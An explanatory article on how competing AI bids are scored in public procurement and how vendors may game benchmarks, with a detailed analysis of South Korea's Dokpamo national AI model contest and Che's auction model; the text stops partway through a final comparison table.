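# Scoring rules in competitive AI acquisitions and the benchmark gaming they invite

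## How competing AI bids are scored, and what counts as gaming

In a competitive AI acquisition, a government body or a firm asks several vendors to offer an AI system and chooses among their bids by a method it has stated beforehand. This method, called the scoring rule, turns each bid into a score or a ranking. It is unrelated to the "proper scoring rules" that statisticians use to grade forecasts. Each thing the buyer scores, such as accuracy, price or security, is a criterion.

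Public buyers now face this kind of choice often. US federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of the US Congress. A vendor that knows what the buyer will score may prepare for the scored tasks and neglect the work the buyer needs done. Whether vendors do this, and whether it changes who wins, depends a good deal on how the scoring works.

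### One purchase from start to finish

A hypothetical benefits agency receives thousands of claim letters a week and wants software that drafts a summary of each one for its caseworkers. It begins by specifying which letters the software must handle, how fast it must work, and which errors are unacceptable. Officials at all five agencies in the GAO review said that defining requirements was difficult. Those running Maven, a military programme that picks out possible targets in imagery, said that the Pentagon had first funded it without well-defined requirements, and that they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables as a result.

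The agency then publishes an invitation to bid that states its criteria and their relative importance, as American and European law generally requires of public buyers. Vendors reply with a price, written answers and some evidence about their systems. The agency rejects bids that miss a minimum requirement, and before making an award it may test the remaining systems on a set of letters or in a demonstration. Evaluators score the bids, an official makes the award, and the two sides sign a contract. Caseworkers don't find out how the software handles letters that nobody picked for a test until after the contract is signed.

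Real invitations can describe the scoring in great detail. The UK's Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) sought a system to support planning decisions. Its *Procurement Specific Questionnaire Evaluation Report for the Augmented Planning Decisions Solution Procurement* lists separate parts in its contents for a demonstration, business outcomes and functional requirements. The criteria for the demonstration alone run to about twenty pages.

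### Three ways to pick the winner

Suppose four vendors bid for the benefits agency's contract. The agency sets a pass mark of 55 for quality and rejects any bid that scores below it.

| Vendor | Quality (of 100) | Price | Price points | Total at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 60 | $1.00m | 100 | 80 |
| Birch | 85 | $1.25m | 80 | 82.5 |
| Cedar | 95 | $2.00m | 50 | 72.5 |
| Dogwood | 50 | $0.80m | below pass mark | none |

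If the agency awards to the lowest price among acceptable bids, Alder wins, and Cedar's extra 35 quality points don't count. In the US this method is called "lowest price technically acceptable". The rewritten US acquisition rules, published as *FAR Overhaul*, let civilian agencies use it only where they would gain little or nothing from a bid that exceeds the minimum, and require them to avoid it as far as practicable when buying mainly IT services. A vendor's quality score matters only for reaching the pass mark, which Dogwood misses by five points. It would otherwise win the contract.

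With weighted points, the agency gives each criterion a nominal weight, which is its share of the total points on paper, and adds up each bid's points. The table splits the weight evenly between quality and price. It gives the cheapest acceptable bid 100 price points and every other bid 100 times the lowest price divided by its own. Birch wins narrowly. Six more quality points would have raised Alder's total to 83, enough to win. The even split is realistic. In *A Comparative Study of Formulas for Choosing the Economically Most Advantageous Tender*, Stilger, Siderius and Van Raaij (2017) collected 382 tenders by municipalities, hospitals, universities and other public bodies, and found median weights of 50 per cent for price and 50 for quality. They also note that buyers often handle most of quality through minimum requirements and give weight only to the aspects on which vendors differ.

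In the third method, the US best-value tradeoff, an official compares the bids and decides, without a formula, whether the better one is worth its higher price. Agencies often rate the bids in words. Washington Technology's *DOD revamps source selection process* (2016) describes the Pentagon's scale, which ran from "Outstanding" (blue), for an exceptional approach with multiple strengths, down to "Unacceptable" (red).

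A recent case shows how little can separate two bids. The US ocean and weather agency, NOAA, wanted IT support for the office that makes the nation's nautical charts. According to GAO's *TechGlobal, Inc* (2026), one vendor was rated "High Confidence" at $4,214,129 and another "High End of High Confidence" at $4,884,604. NOAA paid the extra 16 per cent because of the winner's detailed approach to maintaining a cloud strategy and its plan to use Google's Gemini AI, which the evaluators valued for keeping help-desk procedures up to date. The losing vendor protested to GAO, which hears such complaints, and GAO rejected the protest.

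Agencies rate bids in words, even though points are easier to add, partly because of legal history. Edwards (2022), in *Numerical Scoring in Source Selection*, explains that some agencies restricted or banned numerical scores after a run of protests in the 1970s and 1980s. He describes an Air Force competition in which the winner had 443.33 points and a price of about $140 million, while the protester had 382.5 points and a price of about $112 million. The evaluation board argued that 14.7 per cent more technical superiority was worth 22.1 per cent more money. But the points came from grades of 0, 3, 4 and 5, which can put bids in order but are only labels, so a percentage difference between them measures nothing in particular. GAO upheld the protest because the Air Force had let the scores decide without comparing what the two vendors offered. Using words does not entirely solve this problem,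 since a rating such as "High End of High Confidence" subdivides a grade just as a decimal would.

### What goes into the score

Evaluators judge an AI system's capability from several kinds of evidence, some closer to the buyer's work than others. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a grading method, which a buyer can run on every system. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, runs a set of tests on leading models for its chatbot platform, partly to judge whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. Officials at the US standards institute told GAO that no well-defined universal tests exist yet because AI services are too varied and complex.

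Demonstrations can count for much of a bid's score. An IT services competition with a January 2026 deadline, advertised on the UK government's procurement site, Find a Tender, gave 40 per cent of the marks to a working prototype followed by a 60-minute live demonstration. User trials, in which the people who will work with a system try it before it is chosen, resemble the real work more closely. The Open Contracting Partnership, which advises governments on procurement, suggests involving end users in the evaluation where law and circumstances allow.

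At the other extreme, some competitions score written plans. Edwards calls the Air Force contest an essay-writing competition because vendors had to show on paper that they understood the mission. More generally, he argues in *The Revolutionary Overhaul of FAR Part 15* that much of what evaluators score is information the vendor does not promise to make good on. A buyer may therefore award points for something it has no contractual right to receive.

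Price is often hard to score in AI bids because a vendor may charge per user, per vehicle or per query, so the total depends on a forecast of use. The Army turned down one proposal for targeting software priced at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have come to more than $500 million a year in licences alone. GSA, by contrast, chose to pay for its chatbots by usage because it expected that most employees would not use them much.

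On safety, buyers ask about security, privacy, known ways the system fails, and plans for handling false output and incidents. They often rely on self-attestation, in which the buyer accepts a vendor's own statement that it meets a requirement without outside checking. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examined what AI vendors wrote when public buyers asked them for structured disclosures. None of the evaluations they reported used a public dataset, and details of training data and testing were frequently missing, so a buyer would struggle to compare two such reports, let alone repeat the tests.

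### When a higher score is gaming

Gaming means raising a score without an equal rise in performance on the buyer's own work. Suppose a vendor takes some step before the competition that raises its score by ΔS. The test for gaming is to draw new tasks from the buyer's ordinary workload, run the system as the contract will deliver it, and grade the results in the same way. Let ΔP be the rise that the same step produces on these tasks. If ΔP equals ΔS, the vendor has improved its product. If ΔP is smaller, the difference, ΔS − ΔP, is the gamed part of the gain. A single step can easily both improve the product and game the score.

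According to GAO's summary of the US Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), agencies that run independent evaluations should use data that the vendor cannot access and that resemble, as closely as possible, the data the system will process in use.

Buyers can't easily run this test, because it compares a system with the step and without it, and they see only the finished bid. They can observe a drop between the competition score and the score on fresh tasks, but the drop may have causes other than gaming. The new letters may be harder. The winner of a close competition has also probably had some luck, which won't carry over to the new tasks. Small samples add further uncertainty. For a system that gets 90 per cent of letters right, a score from 200 letters has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), about 2 percentage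 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3 points, so a drop of four points is weak evidence of a real difference.

Gaming, as defined here, requires neither intent nor a broken rule. It can be legal, and the engineers who do it may think they are improving the product. Fraud requires a deliberate falsehood about the system or the test. A lie also raises a score without improving performance, so the fresh sample alone cannot distinguish fraud from gaming, but in gaming the system really did produce the results that the evaluators scored. Stilger and colleagues describe a Dutch municipality that rejected its winning vendor after the first delivery because the vendor had promised a feature its product did not have. This was fraud if the vendor knew the feature was missing, and honest error if it had misunderstood its own product. Honest errors can also come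 from the technology itself. Officials at the US disaster agency expected their damage-assessment model to lose accuracy on imagery from regions unlike those in its training data, which can happen without anyone trying to raise a score.

The definition is hard to apply in four cases. In the first, the benefits agency gives every vendor 500 sample letters and Alder tunes its model on them. This is mostly real improvement rather than teaching to the test, because the letters come from the agency's own post, and a model that has learned its forms and abbreviations should do better on next week's letters too. But if the agency reuses the sample letters, or near copies of them, in the scored test, part of the gain may be gaming. If tuning adds ten points on that test and seven on fresh letters, seven of the ten points are improvement and three are gaming.

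Whether using more computing power counts as gaming is less obvious. Many current models answer better when they use more computation on each question, so a vendor can run its system at a high setting for the test and a lower one after award. A fresh sample can show whether the gain persists only if it is run at the setting the buyer will get at the bid price. A vendor that commits to the high setting and includes it in its price has made a better offer, but quietly lowering the setting after award is gaming.

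Submitting the best of many runs of the same system is almost pure gaming, because the gain comes from chance. If a system's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will on average score about 3 points above the system's true level, and those 3 points will disappear on new letters. If the ten runs instead come from ten different versions of the system, the top scorer is probably one of the better versions, and some of its lead will last.

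Last, a vendor may show a version that is not for sale, such as an internal model or a prototype that engineers have set up for the day. The test applies to the product the buyer receives, so the gain in score is gaming, and it is fraud if the vendor passes the prototype off as the product. A version due for release before delivery is harder to classify. Veterans Affairs officials told GAO that contracts under the ordinary rules can take two years to award, and by then any vendor will be selling something different from what it showed. The classification then depends on whether the contract requires the vendor to deliver performance at least as good as the evaluators saw.

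### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting gaming to distort AI purchases runs as follows.

1. Vendors know what the buyer will score.
2. They can raise the score more cheaply than the performance it stands for.
3. The award depends on small differences in score.
4. The buyer cannot detect or penalise the difference between score and performance in time.

Vendors will therefore shift effort from the job to the test, and some will win contracts they would have lost if scored on a fresh sample of the work.

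Premises (1) and (2) imply that gaming is possible and cheaper than improvement, but not that any vendor did it. Premise (4) gives a reason to expect that some would, because they have little to fear. Gaming also need not change the winner. If all four vendors for the benefits contract gain four points of quality by the same trick, the weighted ranking stays the same. Under the lowest-price method, however, if each gains five points, Dogwood reaches the pass mark with the lowest price and wins the contract.

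Each premise can fail. Vendors cannot always learn from published criteria what will decide an award; the losing vendor in the NOAA case complained that the request for quotations never mentioned AI. Premise (2) fails where the scored task is so close to the job that the easiest way to score well is to do the job well, and (3) fails whenever one bid is far ahead. Premise (4) fails when buyers find out in time, as they sometimes do. Veterans Affairs retired a tool for spotting signs of suicide risk in survey responses before it entered production, after deciding that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. GAO's account does not suggest that the vendor gamed anything, but such a comparison could catch a gamed product as well as a weak one.

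## How weights and formulas pick the winner: South Korea's national AI contest

The benefits agency gave quality and price a nominal weight of 50 per cent each, but price had the larger effective weight because the bids differed more on it. A criterion's effective weight is its influence on the ranking. The quality scores of the three acceptable bids ranged from 60 to 95, and their price scores from 50 to 100. With both halved, quality can separate two of those bids by at most 17.5 points, and price by at most 25.

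If every vendor scores 9 out of 10 for security, the ranking is the same whether security carries 5 or 40 per cent of the points. A buyer sets nominal weights before seeing any bids, but the effective weights depend on the bids it receives and on the formula that turns a price or a test result into points.

### Absolute and relative formulas

An absolute formula gives points for the raw value, whatever the other vendors offer. For example, the agency might announce that a price of $2.1m earns no points, $0.6m earns 100, and prices in between earn points in proportion. A relative formula compares each bid with the others, usually with the best one. The agency's price formula is relative because it divides the lowest price by the bid's price and multiplies the result by 100.

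Under a relative formula, a bid with no chance of winning can determine which other bid wins. Suppose three new vendors bid, and quality and price again each count for half the score.

| Vendor | Quality | Price | Price points, three bids | Total | Price points, without Gorse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 88 | $1.5m | 60 | 74 | 80 | 84 |
| Fir | 70 | $1.2m | 75 | 72.5 | 100 | 85 |
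| Gorse | 30 | $0.9m | 100 | 65 | – | – |

Elm wins if Gorse bids and Fir wins if it doesn't, even though Elm's and Fir's offers stay the same. Elm leads Fir by 18 points on quality either way. Fir leads Elm by 20 points on price when Fir is the cheapest bidder, but Gorse's lower price cuts the other bidders' price points by a quarter, which reduces Fir's lead to 15. Under the absolute scale above, Elm would score 64, Fir 65 and Gorse 55, so Fir would win whether or not Gorse bid.

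Stilger and colleagues collected 38 formulas (24 relative and 14 absolute) and ran 27 of them on their 382 real tenders. Depending on the pair, two formulas gave the same winner in 62 to 100 per cent of the tenders. They gave the same full ranking less often, in as few as 20 per cent of tenders for some pairs. The agency's formula and one of the outliers gave different winners in a third of the tenders, and each time the agency's formula selected the cheaper bid.

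Reversals like the one Gorse caused were rare. The researchers took the 315 tenders with more than two bids and removed one losing bid at a time. The winner changed in at most 5.4 per cent of cases, and in only 0.07 per cent under the agency's formula. Removing the winner changed the order of the remaining bids more often, in up to 10 per cent of cases under one formula and 1.9 per cent under the agency's. The order changed in this way when the Dutch municipality rejected its winning vendor over a missing feature and ran the formula again on the two remaining bids. The vendor that had come third now beat the one that had come second, which sued and lost because the municipality had applied a method known to everyone. Stilger and colleagues point out that a vendor could exploit the effect by entering a hopeless bid to help a friend.

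The choice of formula matters more through its effect on the effective weights. In one of the tenders, two bids had almost the same price, 1.97 and 2.05, but quality scores of 29 and 75 per cent. Under most formulas, the cheaper and much worse bid would have won only if price had carried over 90 per cent of the weight. Under five formulas that depend on how widely the prices or their ranks are spread, a price weight of 19 to 38 per cent was enough. These formulas stretch a 4 per cent difference in price over much or all of the price scale. A buyer who used one of them and weighted price and quality equally would have chosen almost on price alone.

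Less obviously, the agency's own formula can give equally weighted features different monetary values. Stilger and colleagues work through a purchase of office copiers with 70 per cent of the weight on price and three equally weighted quality features. A vendor that offers none of the features at €180,000 ties with one that offers a single feature at €210,000, so the first feature is worth €30,000. The second is worth a further €42,000 and the third €63,000. In their experience, buyers who use the formula often don't know this.

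With an absolute formula, a vendor can work out before it bids how many points its price will earn and how much money a quality point is worth. The drawback is that the buyer has to guess the range of market prices in advance. Where quality points come from a published test, the vendor can also compare the cost of raising its test result with the cost of cutting its price.

### A contest for computing power

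South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT has been running a contest to develop a national foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that others can build services on. The project, known as Dokpamo, began in June 2025 and aimed for at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The prize is state computing support. Each team that survived the second round was to get about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for the second half of 2026, at a rental cost of about 40 billion won per team, Han and Kim (2026) report in *Second Round of Dokpamo*.

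The ministry is therefore not making a purchase. The teams do not compete on price, so the contest offers no evidence about how to weigh price against quality. But its criteria are stated and have fixed weights, and the ministry eventually released every team's score on each one, so readers can recalculate the result under other rules.

Five teams entered the first round, which ended in January 2026. LG AI Research led with 90.2 points out of 100, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. The ministry removed the teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI. It disqualified Naver Cloud for failing a minimum originality requirement, because the company had used ready-made video and audio components without retraining them from scratch. This left one place unfilled, so the ministry held an extra selection, which Motif Technologies, a start-up with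 about 30 people, won.

For the second round the ministry kept the split of 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts and 25 for users, but changed what went into each part. Of the benchmark points, 25 now came from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a San Francisco company that runs its own tests on AI models. Lee Seung-hyun (2026) explains in *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*, a newspaper column on the dispute that followed, that the index combines nine tests, all in English, and gives the most weight, 34 per cent, to agent work. Agent work means tasks that a model carries out over many steps. The other 15 points came from a national test with eight areas, including mathematics, Korean and reliability, and two of the eight covered safety.

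Ten outside experts read the teams' documents and questioned them over about five days. They awarded up to 10 points for strategy and technology, 10 for achievements and plans, and 15 for the wider effects of the model. Two user panels then tried websites that the teams built on their models, and rated each from 1 to 5. The ratings from 49 heads of AI start-ups were worth up to 15 points, and those from 185 members of the public, whom the ministry drew at random within quotas for age and sex, were worth up to 10.

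### Why the index leader came last

On 18 August the ministry announced that SK Telecom, Upstage and LG AI Research would advance and that Motif was eliminated. Motif had scored 47 on the index, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. The ministry released the full scores on 27 August, and Kim (2026) reports them in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*.

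| Criterion | Points available | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif | Gap, first to fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 | 4.1 |
| National test | 15 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 | 0.7 |
| Experts | 35 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 | 2.4 |
| Start-up heads | 15 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 | 3.2 |
| Public | 10 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Total | 100 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 | 4.8 |

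With the two benchmarks combined and the two user panels combined, the gap between first and fourth was 4.0 points on benchmarks, 2.4 on expert scores and 5.0 on user scores. Expert scores had 35 per cent of the nominal weight but made up only 21 per cent of the summed gaps, while user scores had 25 per cent of the weight and made up 44 per cent of the gaps. These shares are a rough measure because they depend heavily on which teams competed. Among the three surviving teams alone, the gaps were 2.1 points on benchmarks, 0.4 on expert scores and 1.0 on user scores.

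All four teams did well on the national test, so it hardly separated them and had little effective weight. They averaged 13.05 points out of 15 on it and 9.48 out of 25 on the index, as Ahn Kwang-seob (2026) notes in *독파모 2차 평가가 남긴 것*, a column in the same outlet as Lee Seung-hyun's. Upstage had the highest raw total on the test, 732.4 to SK Telecom's 728.7, yet SK Telecom got more points after conversion. That could not happen if a higher raw total always earned more points, so the ministry must have weighted the eight areas unequally or taken some further step between the raw totals and the final points.

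The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, told reporters that it was hard to call any one part decisive, according to Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*. He added that the public panel had not affected who was eliminated. The released scores confirm this, because Motif still comes last without the public's points. It also comes last without the start-up heads' points, though by only 0.3 points. If both user panels are removed, however, Motif rises to second place with 51.7 points and LG is eliminated with 50.1. Motif would still have been eliminated if the experts or the benchmarks had been removed instead, so in that sense the user evaluation did decide the outcome.

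The ministry converted users' ratings into points proportionally. The scores also imply that one more rating point on the five-step scale from everybody on both user panels added 5 points to the total, while one more point on the index added a quarter of a point. One rating point from all users therefore counted as much as 20 points on the index. Motif trailed LG by nearly one rating point on both panels, and its 16-point lead on the index was too small to offset that gap as well as its deficit with the experts.

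### What another formula would have done

If the ministry multiplied each index score by 0.25, Motif's 47 became 11.75 points and LG's 31 became 7.75, cutting Motif's lead from 16 points to 4. Han and Kim worked this out on the day of the announcement. The scores released later confirm it, since the more exact index values of 47.4, 37.4, 35.0 and 31.0 give 11.85, 9.35, 8.75 and 7.75, which round to the published points for all four teams.

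This formula is absolute, so a team would have needed to score 100 on the index to earn all 25 points. The best of the four teams scored 47. If the ministry had used the relative formula common in tenders, which would have given the best team 25 points and the others a proportional share, a different team would have been eliminated.

| Team | Ministry's total | Total with the index scored against the best team (own calculation) |
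|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 70.6 | 80.5 |
| Upstage | 69.9 | 80.3 |
| LG | 69.0 | 77.7 |
| Motif | 65.8 | 79.1 |

The calculation replaces index/100 × 25 with index/47 × 25 and keeps all other points the same. For LG, for example, it subtracts 7.75 from the total and adds 16.5 (31/47 × 25). More exact index values lower the new totals by 0.1 to 0.2 points but do not change their order.

Motif survives the recalculation only because the index, the one criterion on which it leads, is scored against the best team while the others are not. If all five criteria are scored that way, the gaps in the experts' and users' scores widen too, and Motif again finishes last, a little over half a point behind LG. The recalculation therefore doesn't show that the ministry's formula unfairly eliminated Motif. There may be a case for rescaling the index alone, since no team could come near its maximum, but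 the ministry could also have made the index count for more by giving it more points.

Motif complained that the conversion had narrowed its lead from 16 points to about 4. The ministry had multiplied the gap straight into the score, and 16 points out of 100 is the same share of the scale as 4 out of 25. Lee Seung-hyun defends the narrowing as a proper correction, arguing that nobody knows quite what a gap of 16 index points means and that multiplying such gaps straight into the score would be a statistical error. His argument better supports keeping the index's nominal weight low, and he suggests 20 to 30 per cent as a reasonable range for an outside index.

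The ministry defended the weights by saying that the project's purpose was practical use as well as performance. For that reason, it had raised the experts' points for usability from 10 to 15 and given users 25, according to The Korea Times' *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. Kim (2026) reports in *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation* that the ministry, which revises its targets every six months to keep up with the technology, also said it had settled the second-round criteria after several consultations with the teams, sent them the final version beforehand and received no objections.

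The teams' consent to the rules is good evidence that the ministry did not change them to suit the result, but weaker evidence that the teams understood them. Ahn Kwang-seob writes that the scoring structure was public before the evaluation, while Han and Kim questioned whether the ministry had shared the conversion formula well enough. A team can agree to "25 points for the index" and only later realise that a 16-point lead on the index becomes a four-point lead in the contest score.

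Ahn Kwang-seob nevertheless thinks the decision was defensible, because he sees the project as closer to procurement than to a contest for the best model. He argues that the government is choosing organisations that will run a national model for years, so it makes sense to keep a phone company, a large industrial group and a firm with access to a web portal. This is a reasonable reading of the weights, but it fits poorly with the project's stated target of 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best models.

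### The accusation of tuning to the tests

Before the result, people in the Korean AI industry accused one of the four teams of "benchmaxing", or tuning a model to published tests. They said the team had raised its index score by working only on the component tests where it was weakest. The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026) names neither the accusers nor the team.

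The suspicion focused on Motif after AfterQuery, an American company that sells training data, described itself on LinkedIn as the "sole data partner" for the Motif 3 model. Seo (2026), in *'독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변*, explains that AfterQuery finds where a model does badly on benchmarks and supplies data and training methods to improve it. Its post advertised Motif 3's results on four tests. Two, a banking task and a test of command-line work, were part of the index at the time, and a third had been part of it earlier. AfterQuery had reportedly also offered its services to other teams in the contest.

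Motif's chief executive denied that the company had been chasing scores. He said that AfterQuery sells many kinds of agent tasks and that a model needs such data to become generally useful. If the benchmark score then rises by a point or two, he said, that is because the model has become a better agent. An unnamed industry figure replied that Motif should publish the model's performance before and after using the data. Lee Seung-hyun writes that Motif's purchase of datasets related to the index was confirmed, but that nobody had established any wrongdoing.

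On 14 August, Artificial Analysis acknowledged that training tailored to a benchmark can raise scores without real improvement, and said it was strengthening its safeguards (Kim Mi-jung, 2026, *독파모 '벤치맥싱' 논란에 AAII 입장*). When the ministry asked the company to look into the accusation, the company replied that it had found no sign of systematic memorisation or overfitting. The ministry then left the dispute out of the scoring, and Ryu said that neither this reply nor the experts' review had revealed any unfairness.

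Memorisation means a model repeats answers it met in training. Overfitting means it does much better on its training material than on new material of the same kind. A careful review that finds neither makes it unlikely that leaked questions account for most of Motif's ten-point lead over Upstage. The word "systematic" still allows for leaks on a few questions. Artificial Analysis also had some stake in the answer, because doubts about Motif's score cast doubt on Artificial Analysis's own index.

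The reply cannot rule out gaming that involves no leaked questions. A vendor can buy thousands of practice tasks that resemble a test without copying any of its questions. Its model may then do well even on fresh questions written for that test, so a check for memorisation or overfitting would not detect a problem. But the model may not have improved as much at the tasks Korean companies and citizens want it to do. To find out, someone would have to compare versions of Motif 3 trained with and without the purchased data, using a sample of those tasks. This is close to what the industry figure asked Motif to publish.

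Motif came top on the published tests but last with the people who tried it. Benchmark gaming could explain the gap, but there are other explanations. Users rated a website, and a small research company may have built a worse website around a better model. Ahn Kwang-seob takes roughly this view, saying that Motif's model works well but is not yet a product. The index also tests only English, while the national test, where Motif narrowly came last, included Korean. Motif itself suspected that well-known company names had swayed the users. Its rivals included two of the country's best-known firms, and the ministry was asked whether the trials had been blind.

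Some evidence favors Motif. It did relatively well on several parts of the index that AfterQuery's post did not mention, including tests of long documents, factual knowledge and office tasks. Ahn Kwang-seob adds that the makers of the index had recently rebuilt it around newer tests, on which models everywhere still did poorly. The way to catch a tuned model, he says, is to change the test and measure again. This does not settle whether part of Motif's score was gamed. AfterQuery's involvement shows that a team could buy help with the scored tests, but no one has measured how far Motif's score exceeded its actual performance.

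If Motif gamed the index, doing so did not win it a place, because Motif lost. Without its lead over Upstage on the index, it would have lost 2.5 points and still finished fourth. It would have needed an index score of about 60 to draw level with LG. Under the relative formula, Motif would have stayed ahead of LG with any index score above roughly 44, so gaming would have decided which of the two was eliminated if it had accounted for as few as four of Motif's 47 points.

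Teams could prepare for the other criteria too. Upstage signed a preliminary agreement in January 2026 to acquire the operator of Daum, a Korean web portal, and a full contract in May. One stated aim was to bring its model to the public, and the experts counted the link with Daum in its favour. Ahn Kwang-seob thinks Upstage's main motive was probably to look bigger before it listed on the stock market. Still, he objects that a portal the company bought is weaker evidence of demand than one that chose the model freely, and that the criterion may not distinguish between them. The purchase could well put the model in front of many users, so it is not gaming in any simple sense. But vendors still prepare for the scoring when points move from benchmarks to experts, only in different ways.

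### Motif's objection and the third round

Motif at first accepted its elimination, but nine days later it filed a six-page objection asking for the detailed scores, the method behind the benchmark points, the experts' criteria and information on how the user trials were conducted. It also asked how the experts had used some of the questions they put to it, including one about whether foreign investors with voting rights were among its main shareholders. Motif did not ask to be reinstated and said it would not take part in the third round.

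The ministry released the scores that evening, after the other teams had agreed. On 10 September, the agency that handles the contest's appeals gave a one-word formal answer, "Dismissed", as Kim (2026) reports in *Despite Issuing a 6-Page Statement… The Government's Response*. A ministry official said that staff planned to meet Motif and explain.

Motif therefore got the numbers but no formal account of the judgements behind them. The numbers are enough to check the arithmetic, as above, but not to determine why the experts put Motif two points below everyone else or whether the users knew whose model they were trying.

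*독파모 3차 평가 어떻게* (Seo, 2026) collects proposals from several academics and industry figures for changing the third round. They want the ministry to use a wider range of benchmarks and to define usability by measurable criteria, such as response time, running cost and results in actual public services. One of them, Park Seung-hee of the data company Nara Knowledge Information, pointed out that usability depends on the interface and outside tools as well as the model, and asked the ministry to record exactly which version and system it tests so that others can repeat the evaluation.

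The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has described the evaluation system as "lagging behind global standards", according to Nam. In October he told parliament that the third evaluation was under way. The ministry expects to choose two finalists from LG, SK Telecom and Upstage in February 2027, as Lee Gyu-lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. A month later it plans to start a separate 4.7 trillion won programme for more advanced models. It is still considering what the finalists will receive if they join.

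## What weights a buyer should give quality and price

An even split between quality and price sets an exchange rate between them, even if the buyer hasn't worked it out. On the absolute price scale that runs from $0.6m for 100 points to $2.1m for none, one price point is worth $15,000, so with equal weights one quality point is also worth $15,000. Economic theory mostly supports choosing weights that match what a quality point is worth to the benefits agency, with two qualifications. A buyer can usually do a little better by crediting quality at slightly less than its value, and the advice holds only if the winner has to deliver the quality it bid.

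### Che's model

Most work on this question extends a model that the economist Yeon-Koo Che published in 1993. A buyer that purchases one system of quality q at price p gains V(q) − p, where V(q) is the value of that quality in money. Supplying quality q costs a vendor c(q, θ), where a higher θ means that quality is more expensive for that vendor to supply. For software that summarises letters, θ might depend on how much computing power the vendor's model needs to produce an accurate summary. Each vendor knows its own θ, but the buyer and the other vendors know only how likely each value is.

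The buyer announces that it will score each bid as s(q) − p, where s(q) is the credit it gives for quality q and p is the price in dollars. The bidder with the highest score wins and supplies what it bid.

A vendor seems to have to choose quality and price together, but the two decisions come apart. Suppose it has decided to bid a total score of T. Many combinations of quality and price add up to T, since it can offer any quality and charge p = s(q) − T. If it wins, its profit is

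p − c(q, θ) = s(q) − c(q, θ) − T.

The vendor therefore earns most by choosing the quality that maximises s(q) − c(q, θ), whatever the value of T. It then decides how high a score to bid, much as it would decide how low a price to bid in an ordinary auction. If competition is tougher, it cuts its price but offers the same quality.

This separation depends on price counting dollar for dollar. *Beyond Quasilinearity* (Hanazono, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2024) studies a different rule, common in Japan and in several US state transport departments, under which the lowest ratio of price to quality wins. Suppose quality q costs a vendor q². If the vendor aims for a ratio of 4, it earns most by offering quality 2 at a price of 8. If stronger rivals force it to aim for 3, it earns most by offering quality 1.5 at a price of 4.5, so competition lowers quality as well as price. The separation also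 does not hold under the benefits agency's relative price formula, because a dollar off a low price earns more points than a dollar off a high one.

### Why the best rule credits quality below its value

Let the buyer's value be V(q) = 2√q and the vendor's cost θq, with θ equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2. Suppose first that the buyer scores quality at its true value, so that s(q) = 2√q. Raising quality then increases a vendor's score at the rate 1/√q and its cost at the rate θ. These rates are equal at q = 1/θ², so a vendor with θ = 1.5 offers a quality of about 0.44. This is the efficient level, since any further improvement would cost the vendor more than it is worth to the buyer.

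The buyer still pays more than the vendor's cost. Suppose two vendors, with θ = 1.25 and θ = 1.5, raise their scores in open bidding until one drops out. The highest score a vendor can reach without a loss is 1/θ, which is 0.80 for the first vendor and 0.67 for the second. The first vendor needs only to match 0.67 and keeps the difference of 0.13 as profit. Economists call this profit an information rent because it depends on the buyer not knowing the vendor's costs. A buyer that knew them could offer to pay almost nothing above them.

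The rent depends on how much quality less efficient vendors offer. An efficient vendor can always copy the bid of a slightly less efficient one and keep the difference in cost, which is the difference in θ multiplied by the quality in the bid. The less quality that bid offers, the less the efficient vendor earns by copying it. By giving less credit for quality, the buyer lowers the quality that most vendors offer and so reduces the rent. The buyer gives up some quality that was worth its cost but pays a lower price.

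The best balance comes from adding the rent to each vendor's cost. The addition is (F/f) × ∂c/∂θ, where F is the probability that a vendor's θ is this low or lower, f is the probability density at θ, and ∂c/∂θ is how fast cost rises with θ. In the example F/f equals θ − 1 and ∂c/∂θ equals q, so the adjusted cost is θq + (θ − 1)q = (2θ − 1)q. The quality that maximises 2√q − (2θ − 1)q is

q = 1/(2θ − 1)².

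A vendor with θ = 1.5 should now supply 0.25 instead of 0.44. The most efficient vendor, with θ = 1, should still supply the efficient quality of 1, because there is no more efficient vendor that could profit by copying its bid.

It remains to find a score that leads vendors to choose these qualities. Each vendor raises its quality until the extra credit equals its θ. Solving the last equation for θ gives θ = 1/(2√q) + 1/2, so the extra credit at each level of quality has to equal this expression. The score with that property is

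s(q) = √q + q/2.

At a quality of 0.25, a small improvement is worth 2 per unit to the buyer but earns the vendor only 1.5.

The table compares this rule with two simpler ones when two vendors bid. The figures are averages over all the values of θ the vendors might have.

| Rule (own calculation) | Buyer's gain | Winner's profit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price, minimum quality 0.36 | 0.600 | 0.120 | 0.720 |
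| Quality scored at true value | 0.614 | 0.159 | 0.773 |
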